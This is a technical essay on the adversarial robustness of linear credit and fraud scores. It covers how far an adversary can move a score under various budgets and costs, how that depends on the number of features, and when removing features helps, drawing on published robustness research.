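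The same method works when the budget lets some features change more than others. If the budget limits the norm of Md to ε, where M is an invertible matrix, the survey of robust optimisation shows that the leverage is ε times the dual norm of (Mᵀ)⁻¹w. For example, if each feature has its own limit eᵢ, the leverage is Σ eᵢ|wᵢ|.

The limits on how far each feature can move should come from facts about the application, such as who verifies a payslip. A feature's correlation with the outcome can't replace those facts. In one version of their method, Erdemir and colleagues let features move further if they correlate more strongly with the outcome, whereas Ballet and colleagues let such features move less.

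### When changes cost money

Standard deviations are a poor measure of how hard many features are to change. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argue that budgets for tabular data should be based on what a change costs the adversary. They ask whether it matters that a reviewer could notice a payment going from 200 to 2,000 dollars if the fraud still succeeds.

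Suppose that the adversary has a total budget of 1, that moving feature i by one unit uses cᵢ of it, and that no feature can move by more than one unit.

| Feature | Weight | Cost per unit | Weight per unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| E | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 |

The adversary does best by spending everything on B, which raises the score by 0.6. A has the largest weight, but the same money would move it by only a quarter of a unit and add 0.2. In general, the adversary ranks the features by |wᵢ|/cᵢ, from highest to lowest, and moves each in turn to its limit until the money runs out. Any other plan spends some money on a feature with a lower ratio while one with a higher ratio still has room, so moving that money to the second feature would increase the shift. With 2.5 to spend, the adversary would move B, C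 and D to their limits, for a total shift of 1.2. It would change A only if it had more to spend.

Without limits on individual features, all the money would go to the feature with the highest ratio wᵢ/cᵢ, and the leverage would be the spending limit times that ratio. This is the total-movement formula with wᵢ/cᵢ in place of wᵢ.

Raising a feature can cost a different amount from lowering it, and Kireev and colleagues allow a separate cost for each. The ranking should use the cost of the direction that moves the score the way the attacker wants. The spending limit can also vary between cases, since a fraudster has little reason to spend more on disguising a payment than the payment will bring in. A larger payment therefore comes with a larger budget, which allows a larger shift in the score even under the same model.

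Kireev and colleagues use a similar ranking to attack nonlinear models, recalculating the gain per unit cost after every change. They compared keeping only the best option at each step with keeping the best 10 or 100. On a dataset of card transactions, the success rates were the same to the nearest percentage point. This is encouraging for quick checks, but the fraudster could change only three features in that dataset, so keeping only the best option had little chance to go wrong.

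### Pulling weights back to raw inputs

All these formulas assume that the adversary can change each feature independently. Derived features violate this assumption because changing one raw input changes several of them. The solution is to compute a weight for each raw input and apply the budget to the raw inputs.

Let u be the list of changes to the raw inputs, and let T be a table in which Tᵢⱼ is the change in feature i when raw input j rises by one unit. Then d = Tu, and

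w·d = w·(Tu) = (Tᵀw)·u.

The weight of raw input j is therefore Σᵢ Tᵢⱼwᵢ, the sum of the feature weights, each multiplied by how much the raw input moves that feature. These raw-input weights replace w in every formula above. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) gives the Euclidean case, in which the leverage is the length limit on u times the Euclidean norm of Tᵀw.

In the previous section's fraud score, adding one euro to a payment raises the amount and the hourly total by one euro each, and the ratio to the card's usual payment by 1/50. The pulled-back weight of the amount is therefore 0.002 + 0.001 + 0.3/50 = 0.009 per euro. Cutting a payment from 100 euros to 2, the lowest amount Melo and colleagues allow in their simulation, would lower the score by 98 × 0.009 ≈ 0.88.

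Pulling weights back can raise or lower the leverage. In the five-feature example, suppose the adversary has three possible actions: raising A and C together, raising B while lowering E by the same amount, and raising D. Their pulled-back weights are 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2. If the adversary can take each action by up to 0.25 units, the leverage is 0.45, compared with 0.55 when all five features can change independently by that amount. If the adversary can instead take only two actions, by up to one unit each, the leverage is 1.6, compared with 1.4 for two independent features.

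The budget and the weights must both be in the original feature units. If a feature has a weight of 0.5 per standard deviation and its standard deviation is 1,000 euros, its weight per euro is 0.0005, and its budget must be in euros.

The table T is exact for sums and for ratios with a fixed denominator, but for other derived features it is accurate only for small changes. For the applicant who claimed an income of 2,500 euros instead of 2,000, the slope of the debt-to-income ratio at 2,000 euros predicts that the ratio falls to 30%, but it actually falls to 32%. For large changes, it is safer to recalculate the features at several values of the raw input and use the largest shift.

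Costs on raw inputs needn't be proportional to the change either. Melo and colleagues make the cost of moving a payment's time grow with the logarithm of the delay. On their scale, an hour's delay costs about three quarters as much as a week's. Because each extra minute adds less cost than the one before, the analyst can't directly rank changes by weight per unit cost and has to compare whole actions instead.

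### Limits, whole numbers and categories

With limits of the form −aᵢ ≤ dᵢ ≤ bᵢ and no other budget, the adversary moves each feature to whichever end helps. The leverage is

L = Σ wᵢbᵢ (over positive weights) + Σ |wᵢ|aᵢ (over negative weights).

If a feature can't move in the helpful direction, its limit on that side is zero and its term disappears. Using absolute weights ignores direction and can rank models incorrectly. Demontis and colleagues simulated attackers who could add keywords to a malicious PDF file but not remove any. One classifier resisted the attack better than another even though its weights were less even. The evenness measure was misleading because it also counted changes that the attackers couldn't make.

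A shared budget can be combined with limits on individual features. Suppose A can move by only 0.2. With the Euclidean budget of 0.5, the adversary moves A by 0.2 and uses the remaining length, √(0.5² − 0.2²) ≈ 0.46, to move the other features in proportion to their weights. The leverage drops only from 0.557 to 0.515. If the budget instead caps total movement at 0.5, the adversary moves A by 0.2 and B by 0.3, and the leverage falls from 0.40 to 0.34.

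Some features can change only by whole numbers. If the number of credit cards has a standard deviation of two, closing one card changes the feature by 0.5 standard deviations, so a limit of 0.25 prevents any change. If B were such a feature, the leverage with every feature limited to 0.25 would be 0.40 instead of 0.55.

When features move only in whole steps, working down the ranking by cost can also miss the largest shift. Suppose that each of the five features above moves by exactly one unit or not at all, at the same costs, and that the adversary has a budget of 6. An adversary who works down the ranking first moves B, C and D, at a total cost of 2.5. The remaining 3.5 isn't enough for A, so the adversary moves E and ends with a shift of 1.4. Moving A, B and C instead costs exactly 6 and gives a shift of 1.8. If partial moves were possible, the leverage would be 1.9. The leverage with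 partial moves is always a safe upper bound on the shift from whole steps.

Analysts usually store a category, such as device type, as a group of columns, with a 1 in the column for the current value and a 0 in the rest. This is called one-hot coding. Switching from one category to another sets one column to 0 and another to 1, so the score shifts by the difference between their weights. Suppose three devices add 0.1, −0.3 and −0.2 to a fraud score, and the fraudster is using the device that adds 0.1. The best switch is to the device that adds −0.3, which lowers the score by 0.4. Treating the columns as separate features would give a drop of 0.6, but the fraudster would have to use two new devices for the same payment. Kireev and colleagues calculate the cost of a switch from the total change in the columns, which they halve because each switch changes two columns.

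Once a score has several such restrictions, the easiest approach is to use an integer programming solver, a program that searches for the best combination of whole-number choices. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) presents a tool that uses such a solver to find the lowest-cost changes that would get a refused applicant accepted. The tool lists the possible values of each feature with their costs, and the solver picks at most one new value per feature. The list leaves out changes to fixed features and impossible values such as half a credit card. Extra rules can, for example, allow only one change within a group of features. In the paper's experiments, the solver found the lowest-cost solution, or proved that none existed, in less than a tenth of a second.

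To calculate leverage, an analyst can keep the same list and rules but solve for the largest shift within the spending limit. The original version is also useful as a safety check because it gives the lowest cost of getting a particular applicant past the threshold. But if the list omits a change that applicants can really make, the solver may wrongly report that evasion is impossible.

### Binned scorecards

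In a binned scorecard, the score moves in steps, so multiplying a weight by a small change in a feature gives the wrong shift. An applicant just below the edge of a bin gains the full difference in points between the two bins from a tiny change, while one in the middle of a bin may gain nothing.

The correct method is to look up the points for each feature's bins, take the highest value the applicant can reach, and subtract the points the applicant has now. If the features move independently and there is no shared budget, the leverage is the sum of these differences. With a shared budget, each reachable bin becomes one of the values on the solver's list. In SCHUFA's new score, an applicant planning two inquiries for current accounts or credit cards keeps 38 more points by making both within 28 days, so this feature adds 38 points to the applicant's leverage.

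Small feature changes can shift the scores of two applicants by very different amounts, even if both start with the same score, because the shift depends on how close their feature values are to the bin edges. An average over all applicants would hide the ones who are a few euros from a better bin.

### Models that are not linear

These calculations are exact for a linear score because each feature's weight stays the same whatever the feature values are. In other models, the effect of a small change depends on the input. The closest equivalent of the weights is the gradient, which lists the score's slope with respect to each feature at one input. Multiplying the budget by the dual norm of the gradient predicts the largest shift, but the prediction is reliable only if the slopes stay roughly the same throughout the feasible range.

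Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measure how far gradient-based predictions are off. They make the change calculated from the gradient and record how far its actual effect falls short of the prediction. They then run an attack that recalculates the gradient after every step and record how much larger its effect is. For a linear score, both figures are zero. For one of their image classifiers, 60.1% of the images it had classified correctly withstood a 10-step attack, but only 8.4% withstood 200 steps. A modest shift in a quick test of a non-linear model is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

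The gradient is even less useful for the decision-tree models that many banks use for fraud. Their output is constant between splits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the formula gives a leverage of zero, even for a payment right next to a split that changes the decision. These models require a search through feasible changes, like the one Melo and colleagues ran.

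## Whether more features make the score easier to move

The leverage formulas so far assume a fixed list of features. A developer choosing between a scorecard with twelve features and a model with four hundred also needs to know how leverage changes with the number of features.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the best-known argument that more features make a linear score easier to move. With n features and an average absolute weight of m, the absolute weights add up to m·n, so an adversary who can move every feature by e can shift the score by up to e·m·n. If m stays the same, doubling the number of features doubles this shift, even though no single change is larger than before.

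"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" discusses digital images. An image that stores each pixel in 8 bits discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should ignore changes that small. But across enough pixels, such changes can add up to a large change in a linear classifier's score if they all push it the same way. The paper's attack on handwritten 3s and 7s changed every pixel by 0.25 of the brightness range and raised the error rate to 99%. That change is far larger than 1/255, but the images are almost purely black and white, and people can still read the altered digits. The test used only one image size, so it shows how badly a linear classifier with hundreds of inputs can fail, but not how the damage depends on the number of inputs.

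The changes do this much damage only because they all push the score in the same direction. Random changes mostly cancel. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved that a linear classifier with n features withstands random changes roughly √n times as large, in Euclidean length, as the worst-case ones. They also trained a linear classifier to tell 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to length 1. The shortest change that flipped a decision had an average length of 0.08, while random changes could reach 0.97 before more than 1% of them flipped it. The ratio is about 12, which is within the range of about 9 to 19 that their theorem gives for 784-pixel images. A lender who finds that typing errors and rounding barely affect a score therefore has little evidence of how well it would resist an adversary.

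### The score grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the size of the shift means little on its own. If the weights and the pixel values keep the same distribution as the image gets larger, the score also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio of the shift to the score stays constant.

To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28×28 pixels to 200×200 by interpolation and added a little random noise to both sets. A linear support vector machine, another way of fitting a linear classifier, had a 2.7% error rate at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits took a change of length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The large images have 51 times as many pixels. If each change is spread evenly over the image, it comes to 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, so the extra pixels did not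 make the classifier easier to fool.

Their second example uses artificial images of 100×100 pixels. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half, so the adversary has to turn the entire right half grey to reach the threshold. Each of those 5,000 pixels must move by half its range, even though the classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

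Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a related result for classifiers of any kind. They enlarged images of digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of copies. Doubling the width and height doubles the Euclidean length of both the image and the change the adversary needs, so the best achievable protection is the same at every size. But in their experiments, neural networks with ordinary training became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, while those with adversarial training matched the theory. They attribute the difference to the training process.

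Later experiments with real photographs also found that neural networks become easier to fool at higher resolution. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) reports this for networks that tell dogs from churches, although the estimated number of independent ways the photographs varied hardly changed. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, trained 192 networks on three sets of images at resolutions from 64×64 to 400×400. For one adversarially trained network that sorted vegetable seeds, the change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of images fell from about 0.016 to 0.007, on a scale from 0 to 1, as resolution rose. They leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the networks. These results are weak evidence about linear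 scores, for which the calculation is exact.

### One hundred features and one thousand

Whether the score's ordinary spread grows as fast as the shift depends on how the features vary together. Suppose every weight is 0.1, every feature has a standard deviation of 1, and the adversary can move each feature by 0.1. The adversary can then shift the score by up to 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1 with 100 features and 10 with 1,000, consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' formula.

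Relative leverage divides this by the standard deviation of the score across ordinary cases. If every pair of features has correlation ρ, the variance of the score is m²[n + n(n − 1)ρ], and

relative leverage = e × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

| | 100 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 1 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the shift if each change has a random sign | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Standard deviation of the score, independent features | 1.0 | 3.16 |
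| Relative leverage, independent features | 1.0 | 3.16 |
| Standard deviation of the score, all correlations 0.5 | 7.1 | 70.7 |
| Relative leverage, all correlations 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

When the features are independent, an honest applicant is above average on some and below average on others. These differences largely cancel, so the spread of the score grows only with √n. The adversary changes every feature to move the score in the same direction, so the leverage grows with n, and relative leverage is e√n.

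When the features share a positive correlation ρ, an honest applicant who is strong on one tends to be strong on the others. The spread also grows roughly in proportion to n, and relative leverage levels off at e/√ρ. Even a correlation of 0.05 limits it to 0.45, however many features there are. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits are an extreme case, because an interpolated pixel is nearly a copy of its neighbours. Their objection holds for correlated features like these but not for independent ones.

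No real credit score has a standard deviation of 70.7 in log-odds, because almost every predicted probability would then be close to 0 or 1. A developer who fitted 1,000 such features would get much smaller weights. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor shrinks the leverage and the standard deviation by that factor too, so the relative leverage would still be 0.14.

Correlation lowers relative leverage only if the correlated features' effects on the score reinforce each other. Suppose all the correlations are 0.5, but half the weights are 0.1 and half are −0.1. Honest applicants' features rise and fall together, but the opposite weights cancel this shared movement, so the standard deviation of the score is only 0.71 with 100 features and 2.24 with 1,000. The adversary raises one half of the features and lowers the other half, so the leverage is 1 or 10 as before. Relative leverage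 is therefore 1.41 or 4.47, higher than with independent features. The two income figures with weights of 3 and −2 in the first section had the same problem.

Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting, because the classifier leans towards a direction in which ordinary cases hardly differ. In one of their calculations, the variance of the data is a million times smaller along that direction than along the useful one. Tilting the classifier from 10% to 90% of a right angle then changes only 0.2% of its decisions on ordinary cases. The tilt makes the classifier much easier to fool, but a standard accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal it.

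### The same features under other budgets

All of this assumes a dense budget, which lets every feature move a little. The answer is different under a sparse budget, which limits the number of features that move or their total movement. The table shows relative leverage for the same equal weights under three budgets.

| Budget | Independent, 100 | Independent, 1,000 | Correlation 0.5, 100 | Correlation 0.5, 1,000 |
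|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature by 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Euclidean length of 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Any three features by 1 each | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

More features make a score easier to move only under the dense budget with independent features. With a Euclidean budget and independent features, the number of features makes no difference. An applicant who can forge three documents has less influence over a score with many features than over one with few, because each document accounts for a smaller share of the total.

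These figures assume equal weights. Adding features does little to stop a forger if one document still carries most of the weight.

### How many decisions the adversary can flip

Vilucchio and colleagues turn the ratio of leverage to spread into a probability. If the features follow a normal distribution and the threshold is at the average score, the share of cases whose decision the adversary can flip is

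2Φ(R) − 1,

where R is the relative leverage and Φ(R) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below R. The formula counts the cases that lie within R standard deviations of the threshold on either side, and it holds for any pattern of correlations.

With independent features and an e of 0.1, the adversary can flip about 27% of decisions when there are 12 features, 68% when there are 100, 95% when there are 400, and 99.8% when there are 1,000. The number of features is therefore less of a concern for a typical credit scorecard than for a fraud model with hundreds of columns. However, with all correlations at 0.5 and equal weights, the adversary can flip only 11% of decisions, whether there are 100 features or 1,000. Many columns in a fraud model are derived from the same few inputs, so a fraudster can't move them independently.

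Few lenders refuse half their applicants, as a threshold at the average score would. If only the lowest 10% fail, a relative leverage of 0.14 can move 23% of those refused above the threshold, and a relative leverage of 1.0 can move 89%. These shares are higher than with a threshold at the average because a normal distribution thins out quickly in its tail, so most refused applicants are close to the threshold. Real scores are not exactly normal, so a lender should use its own data to count the refused applicants who could be moved above the threshold.

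### Features that separate good borrowers from bad

Extra features also make a score more accurate, which can protect it. Fawzi and colleagues proved an upper limit on the average distance between cases and the threshold of a linear classifier. When the two classes are equally common and the score has no constant, this limit is half the distance between the class averages, plus a term that grows with the error rate. Even an accurate linear score is therefore easy to move if good and bad borrowers have similar average feature values.

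Suppose defaulters are 0.3 standard deviations worse than other borrowers on every feature, and the features are independent within each group. The score weights all features equally, and the threshold is halfway between the two groups' average scores. Improving every feature by 0.15 standard deviations brings the average defaulter to the threshold, however many features there are. If every feature improves by e standard deviations, the share of defaulters who pass is Φ((e − 0.15)√n), where n is the number of features and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

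| Change to each feature | 100 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 5.7% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 94% |

Adding features helps an adversary only if the budget per feature is larger than half the gap between the groups on a typical feature. An adversary who can move each feature by 0.2 does better against the longer score, but one who can move each by only 0.1 does worse, because the distance between the groups also grows with n and half of it stays larger than the total change the adversary can make. A lender can estimate the typical gap from its own records. Features that barely separate the groups are a poor choice under a dense budget, since even a small change can close their gap.

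### Changes that leave the true score alone

The leverage calculations in the previous section cover genuine changes that leave the true risk unchanged. Vilucchio and colleagues call such a change consistent if it flips the decision. They call a change inconsistent if it also alters the true score, which is the weighted sum that determines the actual outcome.

To find the consistent leverage under a per-feature budget of e, the lender subtracts a multiple of the true weights from the score's weights, choosing the multiple that minimizes the sum of the absolute values of the resulting weights. The lender then multiplies that sum by e. The subtraction doesn't alter how far a consistent change moves the score, because a consistent change has no effect on the true score.

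Suppose only half the features in the example affect repayment, with true weights of 0.1, and the score wrongly gives the other half the same weight. The best multiple is then 1, which leaves only the irrelevant half and halves the leverage. The share of decisions the adversary can flip falls from 68% to 38% with 100 independent features, and from 99.8% to 89% with 1,000. With all correlations at 0.5, it falls from 11% to about 6%.

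More training data helps because it brings the fitted weights closer to the true ones. In Vilucchio and colleagues' main model, however, some mismatch remains even with the best fitting method, since a finite sample never determines the true weights exactly. Their definition also excludes changes that slightly alter the true score but leave the outcome the same. The consistent figure is therefore a lower bound on the harm from changes that don't affect the outcome, and the unrestricted figure is an upper bound.

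### Refitting the weights

A developer who adds features normally refits the whole score, which changes the average weight m. Consider two scores that separate borrowers equally well, one based on 100 independent features and the other on 1,000. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 and weights all its features equally, each weight is 0.1 in the 100-feature score and about 0.032 in the 1,000-feature score. With e = 0.1, the 1,000-feature score has a leverage of 3.16, compared with 10 if m had stayed at 0.1. Its relative leverage is 3.16 whether m changes or stays fixed.

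Refitting also adds estimation error. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, study this in linear regression, which predicts a number instead of log-odds. The adversary can increase the size of any prediction error by up to the budget times the dual norm of the weights, so they track how that norm changes as the number of features grows.

Let γ be the number of features per training case, r² the squared Euclidean length of the true weights, and σ² the variance of the noise in the outcome. For uncorrelated features and large samples, the expected squared length of the fitted weights is

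r² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1, and r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ is above 1.

With r² = σ² = 1, the first formula gives 1.11 at γ = 0.1, 2 at γ = 0.5 and 10 at γ = 0.9. When there are more features than cases, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the second formula applies to the shortest of them. It gives 1.5 at γ = 2 and 0.21 at γ = 10. Under a Euclidean budget, the score of a model with very many features can therefore be harder to move than that of a model with a moderate number. The sum of the absolute weights, which sets the leverage when every feature can move by e, doesn't shrink in the same way. Ribeiro and Schön support this with simulations and a conjecture but haven't proved it.

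Correlation between features makes the estimation error worse. If every pair of features has correlation ρ and γ is below 1, the noise term is divided by 1 − ρ. At γ = 0.5, the squared length rises from 2 with no correlation to 3 with a correlation of 0.5 and 11 with a correlation of 0.9. The data contain little information about differences between closely related features, so the regression can give them large weights with opposite signs. The 0.14 in the worked example is therefore too optimistic for a score fitted to few cases without a penalty on large weights.

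Logistic regression also tends to overestimate the size of the true weights when there are many features relative to cases, as *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) shows. Random errors in individual weights affect relative leverage, but overestimating every weight by the same factor only makes the probabilities too extreme. With too few cases, the ordinary estimate may not exist, though *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (2019) notes that adding a penalty still allows a fit.

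Little of this matters to a large retail lender with 12 features and 150,000 borrowers, because its γ is only 0.00008. A new lender with 250 features and 500 loans has a γ of 0.5 and should take the problem seriously.

Even the direction of the effect can depend on which errors one counts. Vilucchio and colleagues used adversarial training to fit simulated linear classifiers whose features were noisy versions of a smaller set of hidden factors. As the number of features grew, the share of cases that were wrong after the worst consistent change fell, but the share that such a change turned from right to wrong rose slightly. Both trends reversed when the number of features was extremely large.

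### Budgets that grow with the features

Ribeiro and Schön warn that the choice of units can determine the result. Dividing a feature by 10 and multiplying its weight by 10 leaves every prediction the same. But after this rescaling, changing the feature by 0.1 moves the score ten times as far as before, because the change is ten times as large relative to how much the feature normally varies.

One of their examples shows how this can happen unnoticed. Each of n features equals the outcome plus independent noise of the same variance, divided by √n to keep the length of the input about the same. Averaging out the noise gives a squared prediction error of 1/n, which approaches zero as features are added. But if an adversary can move every feature by a fixed amount, the squared error under attack grows in proportion to n.

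However, each feature has a standard deviation of √(2/n), so a change of 0.1 is a modest 0.7 standard deviations with 100 features but an implausibly large 7 with 10,000. Every pair of these features has a correlation of 0.5, as in the worked example, so moving each feature by 0.1 standard deviations shifts the score by about 0.14 of its own standard deviation, regardless of the number of features.

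The same thing happened in their simulations with 20 hidden factors and 200 training cases. When the per-feature budget grew with √n relative to the features, the error under attack rose steadily as they added features. When the budget grew only with √(log n), roughly the rate at which the largest feature value in a case grows, the error stayed almost flat.

Ribeiro and Schön conclude that the most extreme results usually come from a mismatch in which the adversary can change every feature but the budget grows with the Euclidean length of the input. They cite Goodfellow and colleagues' paper as an influential example. That criticism seems only partly fair, because pixel values have the same range whatever the size of the image. The weaker point in e·m·n is the assumption that the average weight stays the same as n grows.

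Vilucchio and colleagues also scale each feature to a variance of 1/n, and one of their graphs shows a fixed Euclidean budget flipping more decisions as the number of features rises. If the features had a variance of 1, the same budget would give an unrestricted adversary the same relative leverage at every size. For their main results, they shrink the budget as n grows, because otherwise the adversary could eventually flip almost every decision. For a per-feature budget, this means e, measured in standard deviations, falls in proportion to 1/√n. In the worked example, e would fall from 0.1 with 100 independent features to 0.032 with 1,000, and relative leverage would stay at 1.0.

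That assumption is convenient for a theorem, but a lender would need a reason to make it. A longer application form doesn't by itself make each answer harder to exaggerate. It might if every false answer took time or needed its own forged document, but then the budget should limit the applicant's total effort. Otherwise the lender should keep e the same, in standard deviations or euros, when comparing a short score with a long one.

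## Deciding whether to remove features

Developers may drop a feature because it predicts very little, because applicants can change it, or because another feature already provides the same information. These cases call for separate decisions, since removing one kind of feature can raise leverage while removing another lowers it. Published studies often treat them together, which is part of why some recommend using fewer features and others recommend more.

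### The case for a shorter list

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which weak features make a classifier very accurate and very easy to fool. Each case belongs to one of two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also many independent weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of η in one class and −η in the other.

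With 900 weak features and η = 0.1, each weak feature points to the right class only 54% of the time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time because the errors largely cancel. A developer who looks only at ordinary accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features. If an adversary can move every feature by 0.2, or 2η, each weak feature looks as if it came from the other class, and their average is right only 0.1% of the time. The same change can't reverse the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses it alone is still right 95% of the time.

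Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this trade-off on such data. If a classifier errs on a share δ of ordinary cases, its accuracy under the attack is at most 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary cases is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate is at most 76% accurate under attack. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit holds even for a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

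They found a similar pattern in a linear classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s. After ordinary training, it was 92% accurate on new digits but only 15% accurate when an adversary could move each pixel by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to about 75% and cut the sum of the absolute weights from 41 to 14, which reduces leverage under this budget by two thirds. The effect on ordinary accuracy is unclear because the published table gives the retrained classifier a lower score on untouched test digits (70%) than on attacked ones, which can't be right for a worst-case attack.

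Tsipras and colleagues then tried removing features without adversarial training. They ranked the pixels by correlation with the label and fitted an ordinary classifier to the highest-ranked ones. With only a few pixels, this classifier withstood the attack better than the adversarially trained one. Adding more pixels made it more accurate on unaltered digits but easier to fool.

One rule of thumb is that a feature helps under attack only if its average product with the label is at least as large as the amount an adversary can change the feature. For a standardised credit feature and two equally common groups, that product is half the gap between the average good borrower and the average defaulter. If applicants can move each feature by 0.1, a feature with a gap of 0.3 is worth keeping, but one with a gap of 0.1 isn't.

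Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, tested feature removal on three datasets. They fitted logistic regression with the lasso, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and pushes many of them to zero. They varied the strength of the penalty to get models with different numbers of features. For each model, they searched for the smallest change that would flip a decision, measured by total movement, by Euclidean length and by the largest change to any one feature.

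On handwritten 7s and 9s, cutting the model from 784 pixels to 10 made it harder to fool but lowered its performance by about 4.5%. The smallest change that fooled the model, scaled for the number of features, became 4 times as large when measured by total movement, 7 times by Euclidean length and 10 times by the largest change to any one pixel. A model with 100 pixels performed about 1.5% worse than the full model and was roughly twice as hard to fool, based on the average of the three scaled measures.

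The other two datasets concern malicious software. For ransomware, cutting the features from 232 to 10 made the model about 3.5 times as hard to fool on the same average, with a loss of about 6%. Keeping 50 features doubled the average with very little loss. For malicious PDF files, cutting the keywords from 114 to 10 raised the average by about 70%, with a loss of only 0.3%. The loss depends on how much the discarded features were contributing, so a developer can't assume a fixed loss from shortening the list.

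Removal is easiest to justify for features that contribute nothing. Bao and colleagues illustrate this with two features, only one of which differs between the classes. A linear classifier fitted to ten cases per class gives the useless feature some weight by chance, which an adversary can exploit. Dropping that feature prevents this without reducing accuracy.

### The case for keeping features

Removing a feature doesn't remove the behaviour it measured. For example, if a spam filter checks for "money" but not "cash", spammers can write "cash" instead. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, call this cross-substitution. Earlier models of evasion penalised the spammer for every word removed or added, whereas theirs doesn't penalise swaps between equivalent words.

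They kept the words whose frequency differed most between spam and legitimate email, and trained four kinds of classifier on them, including a linear one. A simulated spammer with a limited number of queries then rewrote each spam message in the test set to try to get past the classifier, changing it as little as possible. On the Enron email collection, they repeated this while varying the number of words kept from 5 to 1,000.

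Without an adversary, the error rate was typically lowest at a moderate number of words. The best number tended to be higher when there was an adversary, whether or not the spammer could use substitutes. Evasion caused more errors when substitutes were available, especially when each word had many. When a large share of the email was malicious, evasion could account for most of the errors.

Borrowers can also substitute one kind of debt for another. Suppose a score subtracts 0.1 for every 1,000 euros of card debt and ignores store credit, which the developer dropped because few applicants had any. An applicant who moves 3,000 euros from a card to a store account gains 0.3 without reducing their total debt. Putting store credit back as a separate feature may not eliminate this gain. If the refitted weights per 1,000 euros are −0.12 for card debt and −0.04 for store credit, the same move still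 gains 0.24.

Li and Vorobeychik's first remedy is to combine substitutes into one feature. For words, this feature can show whether any word in the group is present, or count them all. For the borrower, it would be total short-term debt, which doesn't change when money moves from one account to another. Combining features shortens the list, but the score still covers everything the applicant could switch to. On the Enron emails, the grouped classifier often beat two existing methods designed to withstand adversaries. It did relatively poorly on another collection, Ling-spam, where an ordinary classifier already made few errors.

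Their second remedy fits a linear classifier while accounting for how the spammer will respond, and uses a lasso penalty to favour fewer features. It had lower error than the alternatives on all three datasets they tested. When they allowed the spammer more queries, the method gave nonzero weights to more words, despite the lasso penalty. This supports keeping more features against a stronger adversary, at least when the adversary is penalized for each change.

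Zhang and colleagues looked at which features to keep instead of only how many. Ordinary selection picks the subset with the best accuracy. They added a second term, so that the quantity to maximise is

accuracy + λ × (average number of changes needed to evade),

where λ sets how much security counts. Their procedure starts with no features and tries adding each candidate in turn. For every candidate it refits the classifier and simulates attacks on it, and then it keeps the candidate with the best total. A second version starts with all the features and removes them one at a time.

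They tested the first version on a linear spam filter with up to 500 words. They chose λ so that, at a 1% false positive rate, the filter would lose at most 1% of its detection rate on unaltered spam. At 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, the two selection methods did about equally well on unaltered messages, but the new one caught significantly more of the altered spam. The new method delayed evasion but did not prevent it. Even a spammer who knew which words the filter used but had to train a substitute filter on 500 emails could get almost any message through by changing up to 20 words.

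Across 200 linear classifiers, Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how evenly the weights were spread and how many changes an attack needed. A developer who wants to select features for security should therefore count the changes directly by simulating the attack, even though this takes longer.

### Scaling for the number of features

Bao and colleagues consider it unfair that earlier studies, including Zhang and colleagues' work, compare the total change needed across models with different numbers of features, because the same total is a larger proportional change when there are fewer features. They therefore divide the total change by the number of features, n, and the Euclidean length of the change by √n. The largest change to any single feature needs no scaling. When inputs range from 0 to 1, each result is a fraction of the largest possible change.

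The scaling reverses one of their main results. Before scaling, fooling the full 784-pixel model took three times as much total movement as fooling the 10-pixel model. The unscaled Euclidean length of the change was about the same for every model size except the smallest, where it was lower. Without scaling, the model with fewer features is harder to fool only when the limit is on the largest change to any one feature.

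The two published figures for total movement are inconsistent. If the total falls to a third while the number of features falls from 784 to 10, the total divided by the number of features should rise about 26-fold, not 4-fold. With either figure, the conclusion still depends on whether you divide by the number of features.

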